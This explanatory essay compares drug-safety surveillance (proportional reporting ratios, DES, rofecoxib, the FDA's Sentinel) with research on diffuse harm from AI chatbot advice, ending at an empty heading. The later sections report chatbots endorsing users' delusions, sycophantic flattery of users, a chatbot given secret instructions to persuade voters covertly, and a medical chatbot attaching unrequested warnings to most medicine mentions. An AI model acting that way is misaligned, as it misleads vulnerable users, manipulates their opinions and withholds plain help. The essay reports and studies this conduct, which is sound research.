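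The share of reactions that doctors report varies with the drug, the reaction and the amount of publicity, so regulators can't assume it is always 6% and multiply the number of reports by 17 to get the true total. The 94% that go unreported also includes only reactions that somebody had recognised, at least in a study. Doctors seldom recognise diffuse harms, so the unreported share of those is probably much closer to 100%.

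### Comparing reports with other reports

Regulators don't know the exposure behind a pile of reports, so they compare one drug's reports with those for other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the share of a drug's reports that mention a given outcome, divided by the share of all other drugs' reports that mention it:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports that mention both the drug and the outcome, and b is the number of other reports about the drug. For all other drugs together, c is the number of reports that mention the outcome and d is the number that do not. The counts below are invented.

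| | Liver failure | Heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| Reports about the drug | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Those that mention the outcome | 50 (5%) | 80 (8%) |
| Reports about all other drugs | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Those that mention the outcome | 1,000 (1%) | 7,000 (7%) |
| Proportional reporting ratio | 5 | 1.14 |

In 2001 the British researchers Evans, Waller and Davis proposed that regulators investigate any combination of drug and outcome with at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a difference too large to put down to chance. Liver failure easily meets these criteria, so it is a signal, meaning information that suggests a possible new link and is strong enough to justify investigation. Heart attack, with a ratio of 1.14, falls well short of the required 2.

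Uniform under-reporting does not distort the ratio. If doctors report one in ten of everything, both shares stay the same. But the ratio measures how unusual a drug's reports are, not how much harm the drug does. Suppose the drug in the table has 2 million users in a year. It causes liver failure in 1 in 10,000 of them, and gives 2 in every 1,000 a heart attack they would not otherwise have had. That makes 200 cases of liver failure and 4,000 additional heart attacks, on top of 10,000 that would have happened anyway. Doctors have reported a quarter of the liver failures and fewer than 1% of the heart attacks. An official who relied on the ratio would investigate the liver failures and ignore the additional heart attacks, although there were 20 times as many.

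### A cancer two decades later

Doctors are also unlikely to report a harm that appears long after the treatment. From the 1940s they gave pregnant women diethylstilboestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to prevent miscarriage. In the late 1960s, gynaecologists in Boston were seeing several young women with the same cancer, adenocarcinoma of the vagina, and one patient's mother connected her daughter's tumour with the drug.

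Arthur Herbst, Howard Ulfelder and David Poskanzer tested the idea with a case-control study, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in April 1971. Such a study compares the histories of people who already have a disease (the cases) with those of similar people who do not (the controls). They had eight cases, aged 15 to 22. For each patient they chose as controls four women born at the same hospital within a few days of her, and they interviewed the mothers of all 40. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES during the pregnancy, and none of the other 32 mothers had.

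In seven of the eight sets of five mothers, exactly one had taken DES, and each time she was the patient's mother. If DES had nothing to do with the cancer, the chance of this would be (1/5)^7, or 1 in 78,125. The gap is much too wide to be explained by differences in recall, though interviews about events two decades old can mislead, since the mother of a sick daughter may search her memory harder than other mothers do. In November 1971 the FDA told doctors not to give DES in pregnancy.

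A trial would almost certainly have missed the cancer. Researchers in Chicago ran one and reported in 1953 that DES did not prevent miscarriage, though many doctors went on prescribing it. About 840 women in that trial took DES, so they would have had around 420 daughters. Later studies put a daughter's risk of the cancer at roughly 1 in 1,000, so the Chicago team would probably have seen no cases even if they had followed every girl for twenty years. Eight patients were enough in Boston because the researchers started with patients who had the cancer and looked back for its cause.

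DES also seems to have done diffuse harm to the mothers. From 1984, researchers reported that women who had taken it in pregnancy later developed breast cancer about 30% to 40% more often than similar women who had not. Breast cancer is common, and a doctor treating it in a woman of 60 would have no reason to ask what she took for a pregnancy in 1950. The daughters' cancer was linked to DES thirteen years earlier, although it affected far fewer people.

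### Rofecoxib in trials

Merck began selling rofecoxib in 1999 under the name Vioxx. Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two related enzymes, one that promotes inflammation and one that helps protect the stomach. Rofecoxib mainly blocked the first, so patients could hope for pain relief with fewer bleeding ulcers.

Merck tested this in a trial called VIGOR. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* (El-Malah, Gineinah and colleagues, 2022) reports that 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either rofecoxib or naproxen, and that the rofecoxib group had about half as many serious stomach and bowel complications. The rofecoxib group also had more heart attacks. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018) gives the proportions as 0.5% on rofecoxib and 0.1% on naproxen, or about 20 patients against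 4. The FDA received these results in June 2000.

The trial had no placebo group, so the difference could mean either that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them, as aspirin does. The VIGOR researchers favoured the second explanation, and Merck promoted it. It was never very plausible on its own, because naproxen would have had to prevent four heart attacks in every five, and in most trials aspirin prevents well under half. But with only 24 heart attacks in the trial, the true difference could have been much smaller than fivefold. In April 2002 the FDA had Merck add a warning about heart attacks and strokes to the label, and the drug stayed on sale.

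The answer came from APPROVe, a trial Merck ran to test whether rofecoxib could stop bowel polyps from growing back. About 2,600 people took either the drug or a placebo. Bresalier and colleagues reported in 2005 that 46 people in the rofecoxib group and 26 in the placebo group had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, a relative risk of about 1.9. The difference appeared after 18 months of treatment. VIGOR's result had been explained by the comparison drug protecting the heart, but a placebo has no such effect. The trial ended early, and Merck withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004.

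Spontaneous reports contributed very little to detecting the link between rofecoxib and heart attacks. Patadia and colleagues searched the WHO database using a more cautious measure related to the proportional reporting ratio, again with an alarm threshold of 2. The figure for rofecoxib and heart attacks passed 2 only in the last quarter of 2004, after the withdrawal, and by 2008 it was above 48. Of the 2,422 heart attacks eventually reported, 93% had happened before the withdrawal. Doctors and patients had evidently gone back over old cases after hearing the news, perhaps from lawyers. The team's listed search terms leave out the plain term "myocardial infarction", so the search may have missed some early reports, but that would not explain why so many people reported old heart attacks only after the withdrawal.

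### How many people rofecoxib harmed

David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 additional cases of serious coronary heart disease in the United States. They combined the number of prescriptions, about 107 million, with relative risks from the trials and background rates from earlier studies of people on similar painkillers, which ranged from 7.9 to 12.4 heart attacks per 1,000 people a year. The highest background rate is 57% above the lowest, and the highest estimate of additional cases is 59% above the lowest, so nearly all the uncertainty in the estimate comes from not knowing how many heart attacks these patients would have had anyway.

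*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026), a study of British medical records, suggests a much larger figure: rofecoxib may have caused 1.3 million additional cardiovascular events worldwide. This estimate applies the rate found in APPROVe, 16 additional heart attacks or strokes for every 1,000 patients on rofecoxib, to the more than 80 million people who used the drug.

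The estimate of 1.3 million assumes that the average user took as much rofecoxib as the people in the trial, who took it daily for up to three years. Many users took it for only a few weeks after an injury or an operation. Roughly 20 million Americans took the drug, so the estimate by Graham and colleagues works out to 4 to 7 additional cases per 1,000 users. The same rate among 80 million people would give about 350,000 to 560,000 additional cases. This range leaves out strokes and assumes that people elsewhere used the drug as Americans did, but it is a better guide than 1.3 million because it is based on how much of the drug people received.

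By any of these figures, the harm was very large but almost impossible to identify in a single patient. With a relative risk of 1.9, the chance that rofecoxib had caused a user's heart attack was 47% (0.9 / 1.9).

### Looking for the harm in patients' records

Family doctors and insurers routinely record prescriptions and diagnoses, whether or not anyone suspects a connection between them. Moslemzadeh and colleagues used the records of British general practices to ask how soon researchers could have detected the harm from rofecoxib. They looked for each patient's first heart attack, stroke or diagnosis of heart failure among adults who had received the drug between May 1999 and September 2004.

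The researchers began with a nested case-control study, which is a case-control study within an already defined group, here rofecoxib users.

1. They identified 3,218 users who had one of these events.
2. For each, they chose up to four users of the same age and sex at the same practice who had not had one, or 10,745 controls in all.
3. They classified everyone by the date of their last rofecoxib prescription. Current users had one in the previous three months, and past users had none in the previous six.
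4. They compared the proportions of current and past users in the two groups.

The cases included 1,350 current users and 1,533 past users, a ratio of 0.88. The controls included 4,025 current users and 5,532 past users, a ratio of 0.73. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives about 1.21. After adjusting for the matching and for differences in smoking, weight and other illnesses, the team put the relative risk at 1.18 (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.29). They compared current users with past users rather than the general population because people who need strong painkillers tend to be less healthy to begin with.

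The other design, the case-crossover study, compares each patient with himself or herself at earlier times, so it needs no separate controls. If rofecoxib triggers heart attacks, patients should be more likely to have been taking it in the three months just before the attack than in earlier three-month periods. The study found that 42% had been taking it just before the attack and 29% in the earlier periods, which gave a relative risk of 1.83 (interval 1.53 to 2.18). Traits that stay the same, such as genes or a lifelong smoking habit, cancel out.

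The team then repeated both analyses using only the data up to the end of each year after the British launch. In the nested case-control study, the relative risk after one year was 0.51, but the interval (0.06 to 4.33) was wide enough to include both a large decrease and a large increase in risk. After two years it was 1.48, with an interval (0.95 to 2.32) that included 1, which means no effect. A clear signal appeared after three years, in May 2002, when the relative risk was 1.46 (1.18 to 1.81). The case-crossover study gave a signal after two years, in May 2001, with an estimate of 3.94 (1.88 to 8.25).

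That earlier signal is weaker than it looks. Its interval, 1.88 to 8.25, runs from just under twice the risk to about eight times the risk, and the estimate fell by more than half with the full data. The first significant estimate tends to be too high, because only a large estimate can reach statistical significance when data are scarce.

The case-crossover design also has a bias that is greatest when a drug is new. While sales are growing, a patient is more likely to be taking the drug this month than nine months ago, whatever its effect on the heart. Moslemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this. The choice of patients probably makes the bias worse, because the study includes only people who started rofecoxib before their heart attack or stroke. Someone who started a month before the event counts as a user when it happens and a non-user in every earlier period, but someone who would have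 started a month after it is left out of the study.

A Danish study that the British team cites offers some reassurance. It used a case-time-control design, which measures the growth in use among people who did not have a heart attack and subtracts it. The study still found a signal after a year and a half, whereas a conventional comparison of users and non-users in the same records took three and a half years to find one. Less reassuringly, the British team found much the same risk at low and high doses (1.19 and 1.17), while two earlier studies found that the risk rose steeply with the dose.

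All these researchers also had the benefit of hindsight, because they knew which drug and which harm to look for. A regulator who tested 1,000 drugs for 100 possible harms would have 100,000 combinations, and at the usual level of significance about 2,500 harmless ones would look dangerous by chance. Hindsight matters less in this case because VIGOR had already pointed to heart attacks in June 2000. An official who checked the records after that would have had only one combination to test, and could have compared people on and off rofecoxib without naproxen confusing the result.

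Patadia and colleagues found an even earlier signal in European records covering 30 million people. The relative risk was 4.5 in the third quarter of 2000 and later settled at around 2. But their method did not correct for differences between people who took rofecoxib and people who didn't, so part of the early figure may be due to bias. They note that in practice researchers would have waited six months to a year for the data.

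### Counting heart attacks at two hospitals

Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues (2007), in *The Tell-Tale Heart*, counted the heart attack patients at two Boston hospitals each month from 1997 to early 2006, without looking at individual prescriptions. They used the first two years as a baseline, kept a running total of how far each later month exceeded it, and set an alarm level that chance alone would reach about once in 50 months.

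The total first passed that level in January 2000, eight months after rofecoxib went on sale. It did so again in November 2000 and stayed above that level for 48 months in a row, until just after the withdrawal. The hospitals treated 3,475 heart attack patients in 1997, 4,644 in 2001 and 3,641 in 2005. The rate of hospital stays for heart attacks was 18.5% higher while rofecoxib was on the market than before and after. Admissions for appendicitis and pneumonia did not follow the same pattern, so the hospitals had not simply become busier.

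The alarm of January 2000 may have been due to chance, even though the rise and fall are striking. With one false alarm expected every 50 months, the chance of at least one in the first 13 months of monitoring was about 23%.

The rise was also probably too large for the drugs alone to explain. Americans filled about 52 million prescriptions in 2001 for rofecoxib and celecoxib, a similar drug that the team also examined. If each prescription lasted a month, some 4.4 million people were taking one of the two drugs at any time. Even if both drugs doubled the risk of a heart attack, 18.5% of the people at risk would have had to be taking them to raise the total number of heart attacks by 18.5%. If every user had been over 65, only about one in eight people in that age group would have been taking them. Other changes could have contributed. For example, in September 2000 cardiologists adopted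 a broader definition of a heart attack, based on a more sensitive blood test, which could account for some of the rise but not for the fall.

| Source of evidence | When it pointed to harm, or would have |
|---|---|
| Hospital trends, Brownstein and colleagues | January 2000, perhaps by chance, then continuously from November 2000 |
| VIGOR trial | June 2000 |
| European records, Patadia and colleagues | July to September 2000, plus up to a year's wait for data |
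| British records, case-crossover, Moslemzadeh and colleagues | May 2001 |
| British records, nested case-control, Moslemzadeh and colleagues | May 2002 |
| APPROVe trial | September 2004 |
| WHO case reports, Patadia and colleagues | October to December 2004 |

The first warning in this list that deserved much confidence came from a randomised trial, before records could have given one, so the FDA suspected a problem early. For the next four years it lacked a different kind of evidence that could show whether rofecoxib or naproxen was responsible. Studies of records could probably have supplied some by 2001 or 2002.

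### Sentinel

In 2007 Congress ordered the FDA to build a system for studying drug risks in existing health data. The system, Sentinel, relies mainly on the claims that doctors, hospitals and pharmacies send to insurers. Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) explains that each insurer keeps its own data but converts them to a common format. To study a drug, Sentinel's staff send every insurer the same computer program, and the insurers run it and return only summary results. Sentinel Initiative's *What's Happening with Sentinel* reports that records are still accumulating for about 138.7 million people.

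The FDA mostly uses Sentinel to check suspicions that arose elsewhere. For example, its staff read a published case report about an infant whose blood sugar had dropped dangerously on nadolol, a type of heart drug called a beta-blocker. They used Sentinel to find out how many children took beta-blockers and how often their blood sugar dropped dangerously. These findings, together with evidence from other sources, led to new warnings for all beta-blockers.

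More often the result is reassuring. Some people taking GLP-1 drugs, the group of diabetes and weight-loss medicines that includes Wegovy, had reported suicidal thoughts. Such thoughts are common in the general population, so the reports could not show whether the drugs caused them. FDA researchers used Sentinel to compare people starting a GLP-1 drug with people starting another kind of diabetes medicine, so that both groups had similar illnesses. The comparison covered 2,243,138 people, according to The Medical Letter. The GLP-1 users were no more likely than the others to harm themselves. The Sentinel Initiative says the FDA also considered a combined analysis of clinical trials and a review of published studies. In January 2026 the FDA asked the manufacturers to remove the warning about suicidal behaviour from the drugs' labels.

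After small studies linked varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, to heart and psychiatric problems, the FDA required its most prominent kind of warning. Sheikh and colleagues then compared varenicline with other stop-smoking treatments in a large set of British records and did not find the extra risk. Sheikh, who describes the case in *Towards next-generation pharmacovigilance capabilities for the UK*, calls Britain's present pharmacovigilance (drug safety monitoring) "largely passive" and wants computers to run such comparisons continuously on linked National Health Service records.

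Between 2022 and 2024 the FDA worked on 86 Sentinel studies. According to the Sentinel Operations Center, 17 of them helped the agency conclude that it did not need to act, and Sentinel contributed to four label changes and one withdrawal. Such studies can rule out large effects more reliably than small ones. Chance hardly matters with millions of patients, but the people who take a drug always differ somewhat from those who don't, in ways that insurance claims do not fully show. These differences can easily hide a 10% rise in risk or create the appearance of one, so the studies could not detect a 2% rise in a common cause of death.

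Since 2022 the FDA has also used Sentinel to look for unsuspected harms. Its software, TreeScan, searches a long list of diagnoses, grouped from broad to specific, for any unusually common among new users of a drug. For semaglutide, the ingredient of Wegovy, it flagged nausea, diarrhoea and constipation, which doctors already knew about. By the end of 2024, the FDA had opened formal inquiries into only two alerts, and it closed both inquiries at the first stage.

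From 2022 to 2024 the FDA judged that Sentinel's main database could not settle 134 safety concerns, nearly all of which arose before approval. Leaving aside a group of concerns about pregnancy, the most common reason was that insurance claims lack clinical details such as laboratory results, which was a problem for 60 concerns. In 43 cases the diagnostic codes on claims could not identify the condition well enough. Twenty-five concerns needed a longer period of observation than the data allow, mostly because they involved cancer. A harm like that of DES, which took two decades to appear, would be in this group. In nine cases the FDA would have needed to know who was taking medicines bought without a prescription. Somebody who buys ibuprofen at a supermarket makes no insurance claim, so Sentinel cannot link the drug to a later heart attack.

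## What is known about harm from AI advice

Asking a chatbot about chest pain creates no insurance claim or prescription record, so researchers cannot study AI advice with the kind of records that would have revealed the harm from rofecoxib. They have had to use personal accounts, news stories, doctors' notes, company figures and experiments. Nearly all of this work is recent. As late as October 2025, contributors to Psychiatric Times (2025) wrote that they knew of no systematic monitoring of harm from chatbots.

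### 185 accounts of harm

The Human Line Project is a Montreal support group for people who believe that a chatbot has damaged their mental health or that of somebody close to them. They can describe what happened in a form on its website. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed the responses from August 2025 to February 2026. After discarding duplicates and responses with too little detail, they had 185 accounts, 95 from the people affected and 90 from relatives, partners and friends.

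Pairs of clinicians read all 185 accounts. They judged that 102 (55%) described delusions, and that in 50 of those the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs. A third of the accounts mentioned the breakdown of a relationship, and a sixth mentioned the loss of a job. Four, all second-hand, described a suicide. Most of the 86 accounts that dated the harm put its start between April and September 2025. The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT excessively sycophantic could explain this timing, but so could the opening of the form that August, since people tend to report recent events.

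The clinicians found many accounts hard to classify. The two readers agreed in 71% of cases on whether delusions were present, only moderately better than chance (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and a third reader settled the rest. The form may also have shaped the answers, because it asked relatives directly whether the person had called the AI conscious or withdrawn from other people. Belief in a conscious AI was the most common theme among the delusions, and isolation was the most common outcome.

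Morrin and colleagues call their results preliminary signal detection and make no claim about how common the harm is or what caused it. Many chatbot users would probably develop psychosis even if chatbots had no effect. About 25 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic illness for the first time in a typical year. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and a population of that size would have roughly 225,000 new cases a year. The 102 reports are equally compatible with chatbots causing no psychosis and with chatbots causing thousands of cases that nobody reported to a support group in Montreal.

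A delusion about AI doesn't prove that AI caused the illness either. People with psychosis have long had delusions about the technology of their time, including radio and television, so some would now have delusions about AI even if AI had not made them ill.

One advantage of a chatbot case over a drug case is that the conversation may survive. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a London hospital with delusions of grandeur and hallucinations. Her parents had found thousands of messages with a chatbot going back three months. When she asked it about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she had also gone a week without sleep and had a mild fever and bouts of confusion, so her doctors ran extensive tests for a physical illness. The messages are good evidence of what the chatbot wrote but much weaker evidence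 that she would have stayed well without it.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, another case report, concluded that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause. "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis, according to *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, and case reports cannot show that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse.

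### From news stories to an estimate

The AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD are public databases that collect news reports of harm from AI. Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm in an American user, or had failed to discourage it.

The OECD's monitor had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Many were duplicates or general articles, and removing these left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. The AI Incident Database had two matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Some of the 12 entries described whole groups of users or chatbots, and one covered a statement by OpenAI about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. As a result, the estimated number of harms rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Neither database could show whether chatbots were becoming more dangerous.

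The team therefore made its own estimate, which keeps the amount of harm separate from the amount of use.

1. They estimated how many Americans used any chatbot each week, from the number of ChatGPT users and its share of web traffic. The total rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. OpenAI had reported, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applied to every chatbot and to both years, this gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. These are the exposure.
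3. From OpenAI's tests of successive models, they estimated that 60% of replies in such conversations fell short until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave about 2.4 million poor replies in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.
4. They compared the two trends. Poor replies rose by a factor of about 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3, so the rate of poor replies per conversation fell by a little over 40%.

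They classify this trend as "mitigating", meaning that more people face the danger but each use is less dangerous. After allowing for errors in the inputs, they give this classification a weight of 59%, compared with 10% for a worsening danger and 32% for a trend too uncertain to classify.

On these assumptions, about 31,000 poor replies went out each week in January 2024 (34 million × 0.15% × 60%) and about 29,000 in December 2025 (243 million × 0.15% × 8%). In between, the weekly number must have climbed several times higher while use kept growing and the share of poor replies stayed at 60%. So although the total for 2025 was larger than for 2024, the weekly number had fallen back to about its January 2024 level by the end of 2025.

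The absolute numbers are probably too high. The 60% comes from tests on conversations that OpenAI chose because its models were likely to fail on them, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. If the tests overstate the error rate by the same factor throughout, the trend still holds. More fundamentally, the estimate counts a poor reply as a harm. Nobody knows how many of the people who received one went on to hurt themselves, or how many would have done so anyway. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that incident reports cannot capture harms this private and diffuse, and that measuring them requires surveys and company data.

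### Psychiatric notes in Denmark

Doctors' notes cover patients who would never fill in a form on a website. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, of Aarhus University and its hospital, searched the records of a regional psychiatric service for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings. Petrova (2026) reports in *AI and mental health* that the records held more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025. The search found 181 notes about 126 patients.

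Two of the researchers read these notes and judged that chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences for 38 patients. Delusions got worse in 11 of them. Six cases involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five involved eating disorders. The same notes described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness, and another 20 who used them for practical tasks. The Human Line Project could not have collected those cases, because its form covers only harm.

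The 38 cases are hard to turn into a rate. The researchers searched the notes of the 54,000 patients the service had treated, and 38 is 0.07% of them. Reiter describes the notes as coming from 1.5 million people, which is roughly the population the service covers. The rate among chatbot users would be higher than 0.07%, since many of the patients presumably never used one. If a third of them did, the rate of recorded harm would be about one user in 470, and if a tenth did, about one in 140. Østergaard calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg", and the true figure could be far higher because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots.

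It could also be lower, since some of the 38 might have got worse anyway, as people with severe mental illness often do. The study did not compare chatbot users with similar patients who did not use chatbots. Østergaard had suggested in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions, and his colleagues knew this when they read the notes. Aarhus University's *New research*, a statement on the study, says that the study does not document a direct causal relationship. The OECD's monitor nevertheless logged it as an incident, so anyone who counts the monitor's incidents will include it as established harm. The entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), has an AI-generated summary and states that chatbot use "directly led" to worse mental health and even suicides.

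### What OpenAI's percentages measure

OpenAI published the 0.15% figure for suicidal planning in October 2025, along with estimates that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. At 900 million users, about 1.35 million people a week would show signs of suicidal planning and 630,000 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

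Such numbers are better read as a measure of need, though people have read them as a toll of harm. OpenAI points out that distress exists in every society, so many of a product's hundreds of millions of users will be in distress. In national surveys, about 1.5% of American adults say they made a suicide plan in the past year. A yearly figure from a survey can't be compared directly with a weekly one from chat logs, but OpenAI's 0.15% is not evidence that its users are more suicidal than other people. A crisis line would record a far higher share, and this would not show that it made its callers suicidal.

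The figures are also imprecise, because the software that searches for these conversations makes mistakes. Suppose 1,000 in every million users are in danger, and the software detects 90% of them but also flags one in every thousand of the rest. It would flag 900 people correctly and 999 wrongly.

OpenAI could learn much more by comparing groups of its users. Suppose it gave a new model to 100 million people chosen at random and kept another 100 million on the old one. At a share of 0.15%, about 150,000 people in each group would show signs of suicidal planning in a week. A 2% rise with the new model would add 3,000, while chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 550 between the groups. Hardly anyone else has enough users to detect a change that small. However, a model so cold that people stopped confiding in it would seem to have made them safer. The October figures contain no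 such comparison. They do include ratings by clinicians, who found 52% fewer undesired answers about suicide and self-harm from GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o in difficult conversations.

Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft doubt that chat logs can reveal psychological harm, because they think it builds up over many conversations and depends on facts about the user that the logs do not contain. They therefore built software to detect eight kinds of risky reply, such as those in which the AI claims to be conscious or presents itself as better than human company (*Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, 2026). In their tests, 86% of the replies it flagged were risky, and it caught 76% of all risky replies. A company could use the software to check whether a new model gives risky replies more often than the last one, but not to find out whether users are being harmed.

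### Experiments on flattery

Randomised experiments can show cause, and sycophancy has had the most attention. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. One test, described in the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members vote on who was at fault in a quarrel. The members had blamed the writer in every case, but on average the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of these posts.

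The published paper has three experiments with 2,405 people, and the preprint gives the details of two. In the more realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot not to flatter users and another to flatter them by endorsing their actions about as often as commercial chatbots do. People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. When people read a made-up conflict with a single reply, both effects were at least twice as large.

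The participants thought the flattering AI's answers were better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. This is a reason to distrust any evidence of benefit based on users' ratings, including the surveys in which almost everyone finds a chatbot's health information at least somewhat helpful.

These results show that flattery changes what people think, at least for a few minutes. It is less certain whether it damages their relationships. The researchers measured intentions straight after the chat and did not follow up to see who apologised. In the live experiment, nobody had judged who was at fault, so some people who felt more in the right may have been correct. The comparison was also with a chatbot designed not to flatter, rather than with a close friend, who might well have taken their side too.

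Evidence over longer periods is thinner. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), Ibrahim and colleagues found that repeated exposure to sycophantic advice can affect how satisfied people are with their social lives. In a month-long randomised study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a chatbot that sought a relationship with the user improved mood during conversations, but by only 2.5 percentage points over a chatbot that avoided one. The gain shrank with repetition, and psychosocial health did not improve. People who had emotional conversations ended the month in somewhat worse emotional health than those who talked about other things, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to these two groups. They interpret the result as an opportunity cost, time that might have been better spent elsewhere, rather than as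 direct harm.

Flattery or bad advice from AI can do damage only if people act on it, and many people apparently do follow AI advice. In a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, people had 20-minute conversations with a chatbot about matters such as health, careers and relationships. *Tailored to you* records that participants later reported following its advice, and Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, say that a large majority did so. This supports the idea that bad advice would cause harm, and equally the idea that good advice would help. The finding also relies on people's own reports, and some of them may have been advised to do what they had already decided to do.

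### Invented patients and real ones

The best-known experiment on medical advice from AI is reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of invented patients, such as one with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Each person was randomly assigned to use either one of three AI models or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or their own knowledge.

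When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time and chose the right action 56% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of cases. The comparison group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming one. Both groups chose the right action in around 43% of cases.

Most of the models' medical knowledge was lost in their conversations with users. In 16 of 30 sampled chats, the user's first message left out important details. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of all conversations, but they also made wrong suggestions, which users often picked. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

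Reiter objects that people pretending to be ill may not behave like patients, who care more about the answer and know their own bodies. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are also much less capable than those people use in late 2026, though a better model would not by itself make users describe their symptoms fully. For diffuse harm, the main limitation is the size of the groups. With 600 answers in each, chance could move the gap between two groups by five or six percentage points in either direction. The study would therefore have missed a chatbot that led one more person in every hundred to the wrong decision. Hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT about health each week, and 1% of them is more than 2 million people.

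Chen and colleagues studied patients at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, for a month in 2025. When patients booked an appointment online, they were randomly assigned to receive a link to a medical chatbot or no link. The comparison covered 11,666 visits, and patients used the chatbot before 17% of the visits for which they had the link.

In the conversations, the chatbot attached a warning to 70% of its mentions of ordinary medicines and to about 90% of its mentions of antibiotics and traditional Chinese remedies. It recommended tests without qualification 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues connect this difference to the developers' fear of being sued, since a recommended drug can injure a patient, while an unnecessary test mostly costs money.

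The doctors' decisions then changed in the same directions. The share of visits that ended with a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and the share that included a test rose by 2.7 points, from 23%. These figures are averages over everyone who received the link. If the link affected only those who used it, the fall in prescriptions among users was about 27 points (4.6 / 0.17). Total spending did not change.

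It is unclear whether the patients benefited. Chinese hospitals overprescribe, so some patients probably avoided unnecessary drugs, but others may have missed drugs they needed. Patients with the link were slightly less likely to return within two weeks, perhaps because they were healthier or trusted the hospital less. They reported lower satisfaction and less intention to follow the doctor's advice, though only 13% of patients answered that survey. The doctors thought patients who had consulted AI described their symptoms more clearly.

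The trial comes closest to showing that AI advice has a diffuse effect on medical care. Among the 5,828 visits with a link, about 270 fewer ended in a prescription than would have without it. No doctor could have identified those visits, because 13% of patients without the link also left with no prescription. If going without the drugs harmed patients, the case reports and incident databases would not show it.

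### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A chatbot could also do diffuse harm by pushing its users' opinions in one direction. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one randomly chosen group used a version with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. At the end, some of those who had used the ordinary version had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

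The secret campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. On a ballot question, these effects would correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point estimate is uncertain, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7.

Velez and colleagues emphasise that the chatbot rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income. After five weeks only a third of the group had seen it mentioned, and the final figure was 60%, even after the researchers added prompts about the economy to everyone's home page. This limited exposure explains only part of the gap. If the campaign had no effect on people who never saw a mention, its effect on those who did was about 0.057 standard deviations (0.034 / 0.6). That is still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so a passing remark evidently persuades much less than an argument.

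The result is reassuring about hidden political bias but less so about advice. Someone who asks whether to leave a husband or stop taking a drug has already raised the subject and wants an opinion, so the exchange is more like the open conversation. Researchers needed thousands of volunteers and a secret experiment to look for an average effect of 1 point, which, if real, would mean a million changed opinions among 100 million users.

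### Benefits, and what people would have consulted instead

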